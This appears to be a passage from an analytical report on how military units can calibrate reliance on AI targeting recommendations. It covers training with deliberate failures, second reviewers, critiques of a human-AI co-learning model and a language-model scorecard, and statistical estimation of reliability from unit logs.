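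Training on accurate systems needs to include deliberate failures, because ordinary practice may not show trainees any. If a system is right 99% of the time, a trainee who works through 50 ordinary cases has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes. Kahn and colleagues also note that consistently accurate systems tend to produce more automation bias. Instructors can add mistakes, but if the system is wrong in 20% of training cases and only 1% of real ones, graduates may reject too much good advice. Trainees should therefore learn the real error rate as well as what a failure looks like.

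Telling people to be careful seems to do much less. Marchand and colleagues cite a well-known review which found that automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify a machine's advice. This is a reason to doubt that a briefing on automation bias will be enough. It is compatible with Li and Steyvers's findings, because their participants learned from repeated feedback instead of a warning.

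There is still little military evidence on training with failures. Mezzacappa and colleagues describe one live-fire event where three groups of soldiers completed trust questionnaires before and after using an armed drone that performed with different levels of success. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The results could show how soldiers react to real failures, but with 18 people in three groups, only large differences would be detectable. CSET recommends formal qualifications for people who use these systems in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. A qualifying exam would be more convincing if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many the candidate caught.

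### A second reviewer

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong ones will miss 10. If the reviewer also stops 5% of the right ones, the unit loses about 48 good recommendations. The review reduces over-reliance but creates some under-reliance.

Now suppose the reviewer uses the same old database as the machine, and half of the 50 errors come from that database. The reviewer cannot detect those 25 but catches 20 of the other 25, so 30 wrong recommendations remain. The unit still loses the 48 good recommendations. Adding a second language model may have the same weakness, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

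A unit can recover some of the good recommendations by sending disagreements for another check instead of rejecting the machine's advice. With the independent reviewer, that would mean rechecking 88 cases, far fewer than 1,000. The commander should also compare the reviewer's record with the machine's. The French pilots' preference for human information suggests that officers may side with a human reviewer even when the machine has done better.

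Software can also advise people on when to trust other software. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator that uses past results to learn when a person should rely on an AI. A contextual bandit is a program that chooses between options based on the circumstances and uses the results to improve its later choices. When the researchers applied the indicator to data from earlier experiments, it produced better results in every case. They have not tested whether people would follow it, and a commander could also trust the indicator too much.

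### A model of people and machines learning together

Some military researchers want to adjust the machine's authority during an operation. In October 2025, Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, proposed a model in which a person and an AI system learn from each other. It tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the person's trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. The rule for authority is:

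change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools tested the model on an imaginary cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. They set trust at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The formula gave 0.18, so the AI gained authority at first. Later in the simulation, trust collapsed and the AI quickly lost its authority. The expected military advantage outweighed the expected civilian harm for only 44% of the mission window, so the model's output was to delay, abort or replan the attack.

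Maathuis and Cools say their results show that the model is effective, because it behaved as military doctrine would expect. But they had written that behaviour into the equations. They also chose the starting values, ran one scenario and tested no soldiers. One printed equation makes workload fall fastest when the person does everything by hand, which is the opposite of what the text describes. This may be a misprint, but anyone building on the model would need to correct it.

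Withdrawing authority as conditions become less certain is still reasonable. A unit could do it with a simple rule, such as requiring a second source whenever the weather differs from the test conditions. It is less clear whether mutual learning adds anything. Maathuis and Cools cite a simulated search and rescue experiment in which training people and robots to learn together improved people's understanding of their partner but not necessarily the team's performance.

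### A scorecard for language models

Perry proposes a scorecard for choosing a language model, based on how officers judge subordinates. It has three parts: character (such as ethics and fairness), competence (such as factual accuracy and performance on unfamiliar material) and control (whether people can understand and trace the output). Each of its 22 measures has a weight between 0.8 and 1.5. Knowledge and resistance to false premises get the most weight, and privacy gets the least, on the grounds that military networks are already secure.

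The scorecard's weights do not match Perry's priorities very well. Perry calls factual accuracy non-negotiable, but if someone added up the scorecard as printed, the character measures would account for 52% of the total weight, competence 39% and control 10%. The two measures with the highest weight would together count for only 11%. A model could then offset false statements with good scores for fairness. A minimum score for accuracy would prevent this.

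Perry compared the models' rankings on each test because the tests' scales were too different to combine into totals. Perry concluded that models from OpenAI and Meta did best on the most important tests. The data came from a 2024 benchmark of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Perry had no data for either control measure and proposed that researchers develop both.

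The scorecard also doesn't assess the user. It might help an armed force avoid a bad model, but nobody has tested whether officers who see the scores rely on a model more appropriately. Perry calls the models "junior lieutenants" while warning readers not to treat them as people. The comparison could encourage misplaced trust, because a lieutenant who writes a clear and accurate report on one subject is probably competent in others, but a language model that does the same may not be.

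### What a unit's own log can show

The most relevant evidence about a system is its record with the unit that uses it. A log should contain each recommendation, its stated confidence, the software version, the conditions, the staff's first answer, the final decision and what turned out to be true. CSET recommends that units also document system flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for accidents.

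Imagine a unit that logs 60 recommendations to treat a vehicle as hostile over six weeks. The staff follow 36 and reject 24.

| Staff's decision | Machine right | Machine wrong | Never established | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 15 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| Rejected | 1 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 40 | 60 |

The unit knows the truth in 20 cases, and the machine was right in 16 of them, or 80%. That is a small sample. A standard way to find the range of plausible reliability is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share that were right and *n* is the number of known cases:

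(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

Ranges calculated this way include the true figure about 19 times in 20. For this log, the range is 58% to 92%, so the machine could be better than most analysts or not much better than a coin toss. The range narrows slowly as the log grows.

| Known cases | Machine right | Plausible reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
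| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

The unit would need roughly 250 known cases to get within about five points. At 20 every six weeks, that would take almost a year and a half, and the developers would probably have changed the software by then. Units with the same version could pool their logs, as long as they work in similar conditions. Giving old entries less weight, as some device trust scores do, helps the log reflect recent changes but leaves even less data.

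Dividing the log by conditions makes estimates of reliability less certain because each group has fewer cases. Suppose the machine was right in 12 of 13 known cases in clear weather and 4 of 7 in snow. The plausible ranges for its accuracy are 67% to 99% in clear weather and 25% to 84% in snow. These ranges overlap, so the log is not yet enough to establish that snow affects accuracy, although a sensible commander would already be more careful when it snows.

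The 40 unknown cases create more uncertainty than the small sample does. The machine's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27%, if it was wrong in all of them, to 93%, if it was right in all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the formula cannot narrow this range, because it assumes that the known cases resemble the rest, and they may not. Vehicles on open ground are easier for patrols to reach than those in a defended town, and they are probably also easier for the machine to see.

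Many of these cases will stay unknown. A strike can destroy the evidence, and the enemy can remove what is left. A vehicle that the staff decided not to attack drives away. If the damage report comes from the same software that proposed the target, it may repeat the original mistake and record the strike as a success. In this example, the unit knows the truth about only two of the 24 recommendations it rejected, so it can hardly tell whether its staff are too sceptical.

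A unit can learn more about how often the machine is right by checking a random sample of followed and rejected recommendations. It has to do this before the evidence disappears, for example by sending drones to check ten each week. The sample should be random because staff who choose the cases themselves will tend to pick easy ones or ones they already doubt. The checks take drones away from other work, and they may not be possible for a house deep in enemy territory. When a check isn't possible, the unit should log the result as "unknown", because counting every unchallenged recommendation as correct would make the machine look more reliable the less anyone checked it.
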